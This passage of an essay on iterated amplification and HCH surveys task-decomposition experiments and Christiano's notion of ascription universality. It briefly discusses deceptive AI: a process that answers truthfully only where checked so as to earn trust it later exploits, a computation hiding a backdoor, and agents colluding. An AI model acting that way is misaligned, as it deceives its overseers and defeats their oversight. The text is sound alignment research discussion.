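That keeps the tree's form but multiplies the work. If there are ten branches and each reruns all the earlier ones, which rerun the ones before them, the tree does 1,023 runs instead of ten. With fifty branches, it does more than a quadrillion. Saving the results avoids the repetition, but each newcomer then has to find what matters in a growing archive. She can ask questions about the archive without reading it all, if she knows enough to ask the right ones.

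Christiano said his idea was to distribute the state over many participants, and that it is an open question whether this works. He also asked for an example of understanding in modern science that many short-lived people couldn't share and use.

### A tree that nobody runs in full

The wasted labour didn't trouble Christiano, because nobody has to run the whole tree. In each round of training, one person works with a handful of distilled assistants. Suppose the first assistant is as good as a person working alone, and each person can ask ten sub-questions. After nine rounds, the newest assistant stands in for a ten-level tree of 1.1 billion people, but answering one question in any round takes only one person and ten assistants. A wasteful decomposition may require more rounds, but Christiano expected the pace to depend mainly on how quickly the underlying models can learn.

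This is a good answer to the objection about the tree's size, though it assumes that each new assistant can learn to give the amplified system's answers. Rerunning fifty branches may be harmless in theory, but a network with a fixed amount of time can reliably reproduce the result of a quadrillion runs only if the results follow a pattern it can learn.

Distillation also reduces how much people understand. In the imagined tree, somebody wrote every sub-question and could explain it. The distilled assistant learns only to reproduce the answers, and its weights need not contain anything like the original steps. Even if people can understand every step of a decomposition, the developers end up with a neural network they can't read. Christiano relies on informed oversight to make up for this, so the overseer must understand more than the answers it helped to produce.

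### Formal knowledge and the choice of steps

Yudkowsky had earlier used calculus as an example of understanding that a group of short-lived people couldn't share. Christiano replied that people can distribute anything they can formalise. He sees intuition as a quick way to reach conclusions that people could reach slowly by following the formal rules, and says amplification works well in exactly these cases.

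For example, one rule of calculus finds the slope of 50x² by multiplying by the power and then lowering the power by one, which gives 100x. Someone who has never heard of slopes can apply the rule, and a thousand people like her can work through a long derivation. The tree would then be doing calculus through people who don't understand it. A participant can ask another branch to explain slopes, but the explanation may take longer than the day she has to work.

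Participants also have to choose which rules to apply. If 20 moves are possible at each of a derivation's 15 steps, there are about 33 billion billion sequences to try. A mathematician ignores almost all of them because she has a feeling for what is promising. If the participants lack that feeling, they have to search, or developers have to train assistants to imitate the choices that turned out well. Those assistants would acquire a kind of intuition that the developers couldn't explain. Distributing formal knowledge therefore preserves the capability in principle, but in practice it brings back opaque search unless the participants also understand why they choose their steps.

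### Search with a secure evaluator

Replacing creative insight with brute-force search works only if the candidates can't fool the evaluator. Christiano suggests drawing the candidates from the kinds of proposals that people make. This should make them easier to understand, because people make proposals in terms they know, while a program made from random symbols may mean nothing to anyone. This helps less as successful proposals get rarer, because one that succeeds only once in a trillion tries could be very unlike anything people usually suggest.

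The critic who raised the problem of shared state doubted that the evaluators could cover all the possibilities, especially when a solution contains continuous quantities. Christiano answered that the tree could pick candidates at random. The critic also thought that a more selective search might be safer, since it could steer away from dangerous candidates before anyone examined them. Christiano agreed that brute force only turns the problem of finding a good solution into one of judging solutions securely.

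Christiano is hopeful because the evaluator can be far larger than the search, with many people examining each candidate, and because judging a candidate should be easier than finding it. If the evaluators need a search of their own, they also need a way to judge its results, and this could go on forever. Christiano expects each inner search to be easier than the one around it, so that the chain ends in questions people can handle directly. He presents this as his impression and offers no proof.

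The main test of Hessian-free optimisation would be easy, since the participants could train some networks with it and see whether their error falls faster. It is harder to test that the method does nothing else, as with the Rubik's Cube program that also sends phone signals. Search can therefore supply the insight that Yudkowsky's agents lack, but the participants must be able to recognise a harmful candidate that they could never have invented.

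In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano gives an example of how easily harmful optimisation can arise. A participant asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. She then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions look innocent and are easy to understand. But together they produce a search for whatever scores best on a description that may be wrong, and they remove the reason to accept correction from the user. Christiano concludes that participants must know which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, as well as being sensible. He calls identifying those kinds an important theoretical problem.

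### Skills that work only on familiar inputs

Some abilities may be impossible to split into smaller steps. Wei Dai, a regular critic of the plan, gave the example of translation. A translator has learned from many pairs of English and French sentences, but she can't inspect how her brain stores that skill. She can use it only by reading a sentence and seeing what comes to mind, so she can't use it if she receives the sentence in fragments.

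Translating "I miss you" into French shows the difficulty. The usual version is "tu me manques", in which the person missed is the subject. A translator who sees only the word "miss" can't tell whether someone misses a person or a train. She can ask, and a grammar book may have a rule for this case, but a good translator handles thousands of such cases without knowing any rules for them.

Christiano accepts the example but proposes to keep splitting tasks anyway. In *Universality and security amplification*, he says that translation quality will fall, and that after enough rounds the system may know no French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", which can respond only to the billion most common queries. This overseer can lack some human skills as long as enough copies of it could become arbitrarily capable. He leaves open whether they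 would or would get stuck.

They could learn French from data, as the translator did. One group of participants could propose rules from paired sentences, and another could test them on new pairs. Christiano wants the tree to learn a good policy for using whatever evidence is available, including the work of human translators. He adds that using outside information has risks as well as benefits, so this moves part of the safety problem out of training without solving it.

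The skill the tree learns may also be no easier to understand than the one it lost. If the tree produces a grammar that people can read, the participants will understand more than the original translator did. But if good translation depends on millions of small adjustments that no rule captures, the tree will have fitted a neural network by hand, and the skill will be as hard to inspect as it was in her brain.

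*Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a reply to Christiano's post, extends the translation example to the participants' corrigibility, which roughly means that they help the user and leave the user in charge. Amplification relies on their sense of corrigibility to keep the tree safe. The details of that sense may be stored in the connections of a large network, as the translator's French is, so splitting tasks could damage it. This would be much worse than losing French, because a tree that still aims to help can learn French again but would have no such reason to recover a lost sense of what helping means.

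Christiano says that if the impoverished overseer can support any level of capability, then there is a simple "core" for reasoning. In that case, developers could record human answers to a limited set of small questions in a giant table, and enough look-ups would produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. He estimated that, if amplification works well, there is about a 50 per cent chance that it uses an explicit core that people understand and a 50 per cent chance that it uses a messy core learned from humans. Even an explicit core would only partly resolve the dilemma, because a Turing machine with an explicit rule table can still run a program that nobody understands.

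### The evidence from bureaucracies

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy and thinks that ordinary experience of organisations should make people pessimistic about it. He presents this as a deliberately one-sided intuition and says his considered views are usually more favourable. Defenders reply that everyone in the tree is trying to help. Wentworth answers that most bureaucrats are also trying to help, and that the start-ups of about twenty people where he has worked still had a lot of trouble coordinating, even though their staff broadly shared an aim.

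Wentworth thinks the scarce resource is good ways of dividing a problem, because people are bad at finding new ones. A bad division leaves each worker without something she needs. Suppose a business owner who knows no law has a contract written by a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what she wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would write a much better one, even if the lawyer is entirely well-meaning. If he is right, amplification is more likely to fall short of superhuman results than to produce an opaque superintelligence.

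Dai, although sceptical of HCH, questioned whether the evidence applies to it. Economists' models of why organisations are inefficient assume that people want different things. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiency in the models disappears, and it becomes hard to explain why large firms exist at all. For instance, real employees have an incentive to claim credit for other people's work, but copies of one person who share an aim don't. The ideal tree also has unlimited free labour to use for coordination.

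Wentworth replied that prices and credit carry information as well as incentives. Another participant supported him with a story from a shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another to be honest, but they spent hours each week negotiating rules about walks and takeaway food. Then they agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, and most of the negotiation stopped. The price gave them an easy way to tell each other how bad a risk was, which they had needed even though nobody was cheating.

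Dai accepted that working out such costs takes effort but didn't see why effort should be a serious problem when labour is free. The house example supports Wentworth's claim about information, but it also shows that people with a shared aim can find a better arrangement. A tree could try a great many of them.

Wentworth argued elsewhere that some of the work can't be delegated. Someone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake probably can't tell who would be a good judge of experts either, and asking more people raises the same problem. A defender of HCH replied that the tree could spend more than 99 per cent of its effort on checking, with rival teams criticising each other's work. Shared aims would remove deliberate fakes, as Dai's argument suggests, but not copies who are sincerely wrong. Somebody still has to decide which team's criticism is sound. If learning to judge that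 takes a year, adding participants helps only if they can split the year's learning into pieces that each fit into a day.

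## Experiments in splitting hard tasks into small steps

In a comment on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano forecast "fair" demonstrations within one to two years, meaning ones where the participants wouldn't be acting as human transistors. He saw a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to split a task like designing Hessian-free optimisation in this way.

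He didn't expect anyone to carry out a hard task in full. Models could replace most participants once they were strong enough. Alternatively, ordinary people could stand in for whole branches of the tree and work one out in detail when a sceptic challenged it. In the divisibility example, somebody would assert that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, and would produce the sub-questions behind that claim only if the sceptic asked.

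Two years later, another user asked whether the demonstrations had appeared. Christiano replied, "I think not." He was happy overall with work on easier questions, in which people debated physics problems under set rules, but he admitted that progress was "much slower than I had hoped". He thought enough success on those problems would satisfy the spirit of his forecast. He invited the user to check again after another year and to count a lack of improvement as further evidence.

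Christiano said the delay had changed his mind mostly about people, institutions and getting things done. That is fair, since slow research doesn't show that a task can't be split. But the delay left defenders of amplification without the example they needed, a hard task that people had split fairly. Each experiment that researchers completed tested a smaller part of the proposal.

### When somebody already knows the steps

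In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei trained a neural network by amplification on five toy problems. A short program, rather than a person, split the questions into smaller ones. One problem amounts to following directions through 64 lockers, each containing a slip with the number of the next locker to open. To find where 13 slips lead from locker 5, the program queries the network for where six slips lead from locker 5, then for where six more lead from there, and reads the last slip itself.

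The network starts by answering at random. It first learns the answers to the easiest questions, which the program can handle by looking up a few slips. The program can then use the network's help on slightly harder questions. Nobody gives the network the correct answer to a hard question. A second network learned to imitate the program, so the program itself had to make decisions only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the problem. For comparison, the researchers also trained a network directly on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned almost as quickly but used about twice as much computation per question.

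This result supports one assumption behind amplification, that a model can learn from its own amplified answers without its mistakes building up until training fails. The experiments don't test whether superhuman work can stay understandable, because the programmers understood every step before they began. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks. They also note that the trained network may solve a problem in a completely different way from the program used to train it.

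Even these toy decompositions included a small search as well as plain calculation. To find the first step on the shortest route across a map, the program takes the network's current suggestion, gets a second suggestion or a random neighbouring point, and keeps whichever is closer. Selecting for a good score is harmless here because points on a map can't mislead the program that compares them.

The most extreme split so far was of a puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi. The player has to move a stack of disks, each smaller than the one below it, from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, make each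 move in a separate call.

Each call gave the model the rules, an overall strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. This is enough because the puzzle can be solved with a simple rule, which anyone can follow without knowing why it works. The smallest disk moves on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the turns in between the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve it.

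The difficulty is making a million moves without an error. Ought had warned that the chance of at least one failure rises with the number of calls, so a tree of calls has to become more reliable as it becomes more capable. If each move has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 right is less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵.

Meyerson and colleagues dealt with this by voting. For each move, the system kept asking the model until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). When *p* is 0.999 and *k* is 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, and the chance of a perfect run rises to about 99.9 per cent. They used a lead of three votes and threw out answers that were badly formatted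 or unusually long, since these were more often wrong. The system made every move correctly, although one move took 18 rounds.

In earlier tests where models attempted the whole task at once, success rates were high up to five or six disks and then fell to zero. Splitting the task therefore took the system far beyond what one model could do in a single attempt. But people already knew the solution, and a few lines of ordinary code can carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (finding a plan) from execution (following it), and they supplied the plan so that they could test execution alone.

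Voting removes occasional slips, but it reinforces a mistake that most voters share. If each vote has a 40 per cent chance of being right, there is only one wrong answer, and voting continues until one answer leads by three, the right answer has a 23 per cent chance of winning. Requiring a lead of ten reduces this to under 2 per cent. This limit matters for the dilemma because participants may all make the same mistake on a question they don't understand, especially if they are copies of one person or one model.

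Meyerson and colleagues suggest that very small steps would make AI safer, because developers could restrict what each agent sees, check each step and make it harder for agents to work together to cause harm. This would limit the damage a single agent can do, but also what it can notice. If the plan in the prompt were harmful, agents voting carefully on each step would still carry it out without error.

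Meyerson and colleagues discuss limits in a way that comes close to the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano. They point out that any language model's work already splits into elementary operations on a computer chip, and they hope that there is another split, between those operations and the whole problem, that can still be expressed in language. The chip's operations correspond to the human transistors, and the split in language would be the fair decomposition that Christiano wanted. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no such split, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

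### When the parts depend on one another

Summarising a novel is closer to the work amplification is meant for, because nobody has a precise recipe for doing it well. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano, had models from the GPT-3 family do this in pieces. A fixed program cut a book into sections, and a model summarised each one. The program then joined several summaries for the model to summarise again, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book. If each round makes the text ten times shorter, a 100,000-word novel shrinks to 10,000 words, then 1,000, then 100.

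People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received, so someone could assess a summary of chapter summaries without reading the chapters. Reading the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement. They also knew what each part was for, since every sub-task was to summarise a passage that would feed into a summary of the book. If a fact in the final summary looked odd, a person could trace it back through the earlier summaries to the original passage.

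For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books published in 2020 that the model hadn't seen. Two people read each book in full, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15 per cent received a 5. The tree let a model that could read only about 1,500 words at a time summarise an entire novel, but on average its summaries were much worse than the human ones.

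Splitting the task caused some of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that the request is for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. The model could also miss a theme that builds slowly. Suppose a character suffers one small slight in each of 30 chapters, and each chapter summary has room for the ten most important events. If the slight always ranks eleventh, every summary omits it, and the model that combines them can't identify the character's reason for revenge, even though each chapter summary is good.

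A more flexible split might help, because someone could go back and ask whether the character had been slighted before. But she would first have to suspect it. Critics raised the same difficulty about scientists who each see only part of a problem. Errors also accumulated from one level to the next, so ratings for whole books were lower than for any individual sub-task. Training on the full tree did no better than training on a small part near the beginning of each book.

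Wu and colleagues conclude that decomposition "could be fundamentally limiting" for tasks like this. Their result fits the first half of the dilemma, in which people can understand how the task is split but the split doesn't solve it well enough. The evidence is limited because the program always divided books in the same way, the models were weak by later standards, and every level used the same model, which was still learning to summarise.

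### Letting the model choose the split

In all these experiments, people decided in advance how to divide the work. Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which some agents proposed ways to split a problem in two and others voted on the proposals. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, although that task too has well-known methods.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, gave the model much more freedom. Their system stores a long text outside the model and at first shows the model only basic information, such as the text's length and opening words. The model then writes a program that splits the text, sends pieces with questions to other models, and combines the answers. With more levels of recursion, those models can also write programs and delegate. In the main tests with GPT-5, then a leading model, it wrote the top-level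 program and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the delegated questions.

The clearest gain came on a set of 20 questions that depend on comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs. The text fit easily into GPT-5's memory, but GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. The recursive system scored 58.0 with one level of delegation and 76.0 with three. It still scored 43.9 when it could write programs but not delegate, so programming accounts for a large part of the improvement.

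On a related test that required sorting entries by meaning, delegation mattered more. GPT-5 scored 44.0 alone, 36.0 with programming only, and 56.0 when it could also delegate. A program that can't call other models tends to sort entries by keyword, which fails when two entries express the same idea in different words. With delegation, the program can have a model read each entry.

These results are a counterexample to the idea that a group can outperform its members only by using reasoning nobody understands. The task is split by an ordinary program that a person can read, and the delegated questions are in plain English. However, a patient person could have answered the same questions with enough time. The system is superhuman only in how much text it can process, so it tests the company-like case, in which the whole is too big for one participant but a person can understand every part.

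Letting the model choose doesn't always help. On questions about large collections of computer code, another model, Qwen3-Coder, scored 66.0 without delegation, 56.0 with one level and 44.0 with three. Zhang and colleagues attribute its weaker results at greater depth to programming errors that spread to the models below. Amplification needs a gain from each round, but only a small one. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if ten copies do just 10 per cent better than one, a new model can learn from the difference.

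*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the recursive experiments with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. It found that recursion could also lead to needless sub-questions, broken output, long delays and far more text. Ought proposed giving each sub-question a share of its parent's budget, which would limit the total computation but wouldn't make a bad sub-question more useful.

Another test by Zhang and colleagues shows most clearly how much a good split matters. They gave GPT-5.2 long reasoning problems made of smaller problems that depend on one another. The recursive system first split the problems itself, then tried again with written hints from the researchers on how to split them. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

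| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive, own split | Recursive, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| All subjects | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In mathematics and computer science, the system did far worse with its own split than GPT-5.2 did alone. The hints reversed this, with the same model and tools. This supports Wentworth's view that good ways of dividing a problem are scarcer than labour. The best results therefore depended on people who already understood how the problems fitted together. On a task that nobody understands that well, the system would have to find its own split, which is what it did least reliably.

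### Training a model to split better

Developers can train models to split tasks into sub-questions. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 recorded runs of the much larger Qwen3-Coder model, and the small model's scores on four unrelated kinds of task improved by a median of 28 per cent. Unlike distillation, this training teaches a model to write out the tree of sub-questions, so people can still inspect them each time the system runs.

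In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model only by rewarding correct final answers, and it learned to handle texts much longer than those it had trained on. But amplification was supposed to avoid this kind of training. A model trained this way might learn to ask an odd sub-question because doing so tends to improve the score, and people could read the question without knowing why the model had asked it.

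### Paying the same for both methods

A split system usually uses more computation than a single model, so a fair comparison would give both the same amount. Zhang and colleagues report costs but don't make them equal. On the test that required sorting entries by meaning, the recursive system cost an average of $0.43 per question and GPT-5 alone cost $0.14. The same money would have paid for three attempts by GPT-5 and a vote among them. The recursive system led by 12 points, or about six of the 50 questions, and some of that lead might disappear if spending were equal.

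The extra money explains much less on the questions about pairs. The recursive system cost $0.33 there and GPT-5 alone cost $0.16, but GPT-5 scores almost nothing on these questions, so using the difference for a second attempt would hardly help. Costs also varied widely between runs. The typical recursive run was cheaper than the typical run of the undivided model, but a few runs in which the system struggled to find an answer raised the average.

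*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares ordinary step-by-step reasoning, in which a model reads everything it has written so far, with a recursive version. The recursive model opens a fresh workspace for each sub-problem, sees only that workspace while it works, and passes back only the answer. The paper argues that recursive models generalise to problems outside the domain they trained on. Here a narrow view may help a model learn, perhaps because irrelevant details can't mislead it, whereas critics of low-bandwidth oversight treat it as sacrificing ability for security.

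The narrow view also hides the working from whoever asked the question. Someone multiplying 351 by 5019 might open a workspace for 300 × 5019 and get back 1,505,700. She knows why she wanted the number, but she can't see how the helper found it. To check it, she has to ask again in another workspace, and if the two answers disagree, she needs a way to decide which to believe.

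## Whether the whole tree can know what any opaque computation knows

The person at the top of the staircase-light tree could have found out what the clerks' cards do by asking helpers to try each setting of the switches. Anyone who asked the tree about the network would then get a true answer, even though none of the clerks would understand the network while doing her sums.

Christiano's most developed reply to the dilemma generalises this. No single participant has to understand an opaque computation, provided that the tree as a whole knows everything the computation knows and can report it. Nobody can test a large network case by case, so "knows everything" needs a definition that doesn't assume anyone can read the network. Christiano proposed one in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). Roughly, a question-answering system has ascription universality if it is better informed than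 any simpler computation, under any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to that computation. Christiano expects a better definition to replace this one, and he thinks that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH has the property.

### Reading beliefs off a program

Christiano ascribes beliefs to the tree by asking it questions. If he asks whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two) and the tree answers "probably", then it believes there probably are. The answers are in English, with phrases as long as necessary. Some ideas may be impossible to express even that way, but they can have consequences that English can express, and the tree's answers about those count too. A tree that can't explain a strange concept to anyone might still report that a bridge designed using that concept will collapse. This gives Christiano a partial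 answer to the worry about concepts that no person could learn.

Asking a computation what it believes doesn't work in general, just as it wouldn't work with someone who speaks only Spanish or who answers dishonestly. Christiano therefore allows other ways of ascribing beliefs to a piece of code. An observer can watch a chess program, assume it is trying to win, and work out what it would have to believe for its moves to make sense. Or she can look at what the output depends on. If a program outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number weren't prime, she can say the program "knows" it is prime. Christiano isn't sure this second method can be made precise, because it involves imagining that a mathematical truth is false. An observer can also apply either method to a single part of a program.

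Different methods of ascribing beliefs may ascribe different beliefs to the same program, and Christiano doesn't choose between them. The tree has to be better informed than the program on every reasonable ascription. An ascription is reasonable, roughly, if it doesn't itself do the hard work of finding the answer. For example, a program that answers "yes" to every question will answer "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but an observer who credits it with knowing the theorem has supplied that knowledge herself.

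Christiano calls the vagueness of "reasonable" the biggest source of informality in his definition. A commenter on the post thought the problem was more fundamental. He had argued that there is no general way to infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour, and he thought the same was true of its beliefs. For example, a chess program that makes a losing move might be trying to win but misjudging the position, or it might be judging the position correctly and trying to lose.

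Christiano can accept this because he never asks which ascription is correct. Silly ascriptions do no harm either. If someone says that an adding machine has beliefs about what pleases God, nothing the machine computes would make those beliefs accurate, so they are no harder for the tree to beat. The difficult ascriptions lie between the silly and the obvious ones, and until somebody decides which of these count, nobody can prove that a given tree qualifies.

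### When one set of beliefs dominates another

The simplest standard for being better informed would be greater accuracy about every quantity. No system could meet it, because even learning a true fact pushes some estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano instead asks whom a judge would trust. From the judge's point of view, the tree's beliefs dominate the computation's beliefs if, for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ,

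𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

- 𝔼 is the judge's expectation, the average of the values she thinks possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.
- 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² are the expectations of the tree and of the computation. Each is like an endless table with an estimate for every quantity.
- X is any quantity that stays within fixed limits. A yes-or-no question counts, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.
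- Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) is a piece of information about the two tables, such as "the tree's estimate is about 0.9 and the computation's is about 0.2". It is "nice" if it is simple to define and involves only a limited number of entries, each to limited precision.
- The upright bar means "given that".

The left side is what the judge expects X to be once she has the information. The right side is what she then expects the tree's estimate to be. If the two sides are always equal, nothing she learns about the two sets of beliefs lets her improve on the tree's estimate.

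Suppose someone tosses three fair coins, and X is the number of heads. The judge sees none of the coins, but she knows that the computation has access only to the second coin and the tree only to the first. Both of those coins are heads. The computation's estimate of X is 2, which is 1 for the second coin plus ½ for each of the others. The tree's estimate is also 2, by the same reasoning. A judge who learns both estimates can work out that the first two coins are heads, so she expects 2½ heads. The tree's estimate is still 2, so it doesn't dominate.

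If the tree has the results of the first two coins, its estimate is 2½, and a judge who learns both estimates agrees with it. If she learns only the computation's estimate, she expects 2 heads and thinks the tree's estimate is equally likely to be 2½ or 1½, which also averages 2. The tree now dominates, although it has no information about the third coin. Its estimate can still turn out to be less accurate than the computation's. If the third coin lands tails, there are 2 heads, and the computation is exactly right by luck.

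### Trust depends on who is judging

If a judge could see that the third coin was heads, she would expect 3 heads when the tree's estimate was 2½, so the tree wouldn't dominate for her. The tree therefore has to know every fact its judge knows. Christiano says a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his perspective unless he believes Alice knows everything he does. A system's engineers may have good grounds for trusting it that a user with different beliefs lacks.

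A reader suggested a weaker condition, that further information about the two tables must not help a judge who already has the tree's estimate of X. Christiano replied with a counterexample. Suppose that X is one of two quantities, 10 and 30, and that the tree has both values but no information about which one is X, so it estimates X as 20. A judge who knows that X is the second quantity can look up the tree's estimate of that quantity and get 30, so the extra information still helps her.

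This dependence is a particular problem for low-bandwidth oversight. Christiano doesn't expect a tree to be universal unless developers restrict what its participants see, but participants who see less lose skills such as the translator's. The tree then isn't universal from the viewpoint of a judge who has those skills. Someone would have to assess it from a deliberately limited viewpoint and then show that this viewpoint was good enough. Christiano admits that this risks begging the question.

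When the same reader pressed him on this, he imagined telling her that if she knew little chemistry, she would expect an AI system to do well. He thought she should find this fairly reassuring, even though the system might cause a chemical disaster that her real knowledge would have let her foresee. He also blamed the awkwardness on a deficient definition and said a better one would define justified belief directly, without a judge. But he noted that philosophers have worked on very similar problems without making enough progress for this purpose.

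Dominance concerns what a judge expects, so it can't guarantee that the tree is right. Christiano thinks dominance is enough, because people worry about AI when they have reasons to expect something bad, and dominance would remove those reasons. Suppose a computation designs a computer with a hidden backdoor. If the tree dominates the computation, the judge expects the tree to know about any backdoor that would work. The computation could still succeed by luck, if it relies on an assumption that is implausible given what the tree knows but turns out to be true. Developers who search through many computations might select a lucky one, so Christiano would require the tree to dominate the whole search.

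Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised Christiano's posts in a newsletter, points out that the definition allows a judge to trust the tree because it gave her a convincing but invalid argument. More knowledge wouldn't fix this weakness. Shah believes Christiano hopes to deal with such arguments by restricting what people read, which brings back the impoverished viewpoint.

### How much larger the tree must be

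No fixed tree can dominate every computation, because some computations will always be too sophisticated for it. Christiano therefore lets the tree grow with the computation C that it has to dominate. He writes A[C] for this tree, and calls the family of trees ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. He hopes that A[C] needs to be only slightly more powerful than C. For example, HCH with a budget of *kn* steps might dominate anything HCH could do with *n* steps, for some fixed *k*.

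Whether this is practical depends on the size of the multiplier *k*. If *k* is 10, a computation of a billion steps needs a tree of 10 billion steps. If the necessary budget grew with the square of *n*, the same computation would need a billion billion steps, and any fixed *k* would be too small for large enough computations.

### Why the tree can't ignore a heuristic that works

Out of caution, the people in a tree might reject anything that none of them understands. Christiano illustrates the drawback with an AI system that recommends a particle accelerator design and supports it with physics that people can't follow. They can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large class of useful actions.

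The definition of dominance also rules out ignoring a computation's results. In Christiano's main example, a computation takes a set of labelled pictures, searches for a simple program that predicts the labels, and runs that program on a new picture. Suppose the program has been right about 99 per cent of the time on pictures it hadn't seen before. It labels the new picture "dog", but the tree, without using the program, puts the chance of a dog at 50 per cent. A judge who hears both estimates will side with the program, so the tree doesn't dominate it.

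The tree can fix this failure by relying on the program's good record and copying its label. But the program may have detected more than the label shows, such as a curve that typically appears in pictures of dogs. A more sophisticated program might make a long chain of deductions about the scene. The judge has reason to think these intermediate findings are accurate too, because they produced good predictions. The tree therefore has to know them as well.

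In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu tests this requirement against Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician famous for sudden insights he couldn't explain. In one story, he heard a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of a certain house add up to the same total as those to its right. He immediately gave a continued fraction that solved every puzzle of the same kind.

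A tree can reach his answer without his insight. If the house is number *x* on a street of *n* houses, the condition simplifies to *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Helpers who try all 451 possible streets will find that only *n* = 288 works, which gives *x* = 204. But they can't easily match the other things that the same insight suggested to him, including claims that nobody knows how to check.

Christiano says that a universal reasoner may use an intuition just because it works. The tree has to do more only when the intuition reflects other facts about the world that its track record can't confirm. Even then, the tree can sometimes reason from the track record. If Ramanujan's hunches have turned out true whenever somebody found a proof, the tree may conclude that they are generally true.

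A critic pointed out a limit to this inference. Suppose that a process has answered 1,000 checkable questions correctly. It may be truthful about everything, or only about questions that somebody can check. Both hypotheses predict all 1,000 answers, so the answers can't change the odds between them. If the first was three times as likely as the second before the test, it still is afterwards, and there is a 25 per cent chance that the process can't be trusted on questions nobody can check. If a tree relied on ten such processes with independent faults, the chance that all ten were truthful about everything would be only about 6 per cent.

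The critic feared that the bad hypothesis would have a probability of almost 50 per cent in each case. Christiano asked where that number came from. He replied that a process that is right only where people check is probably not catastrophic by itself, but that it becomes catastrophic if it pursues its own aim and gives true answers to earn trust it will exploit later. To dominate such a process, the tree has to know about that aim, which doesn't show in the answers.

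The critic thought that the tree must reverse engineer every program it oversees, and expected the work to grow much faster than the size of the program. Christiano answers that the tree needs only the facts that the program has learned, not a full account of how it works. He compares this to linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data. Running a regression is far easier than designing the formula by hand, but the result probably hasn't learned anything that its user doesn't know. The example shows that a tree can oversee some learned programs with little work, but not how the work grows for a program that has learned something its users don't know.

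### Four kinds of reasoning the tree would have to match

Christiano discusses cases where a universal tree might fail, and calls the discussion extremely informal. In the first three, the computation searches for a program *f* that fits a record of past questions and answers, then uses *f* to answer new questions.

The easiest case is deduction. Suppose *f* predicts poker games from the rules and an axiom that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. The tree can check how well these premises explain the record of past games. If they gave a probability of 0.9 to what happened in each of 20 hands, and guessing gave 0.5, the record favours the premises over guessing by 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000 to one. Even a tree that had put their odds at one in a thousand should now accept them. It can then follow *f*'s deductions to the same conclusions, so it knows what *f* knows and why it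 is true.

In the second case, *f* makes its predictions by simulating physics. The tree can test the simulation against the record in the same way, but the results may be hard to interpret. If *f* simulates every atom in a room where Alice and Bob are talking, an observer might reasonably say that *f* has many beliefs about them, although the simulation contains only the positions and movements of atoms. The tree would have to search for a "bridging" hypothesis, a rule that links patterns of atoms to facts about people. It could judge a candidate rule by whether it explains what people already know about the room. Christiano hopes this search isn't much harder than the one that found *f*, because physics that explains facts about people must already contain part of the link.

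The third case uses a style of reasoning that nobody would naturally adopt. To forecast the stock market, *f* fills in a square grid of numbers. An observer can read each number as the probability that two statements are both true, but the program doesn't contain those labels. It searches the grids that obey certain rules for the one with the largest determinant, a number calculated from all the entries. Some rules express what the context implies, and another prevents the average of any squared quantity from being negative.

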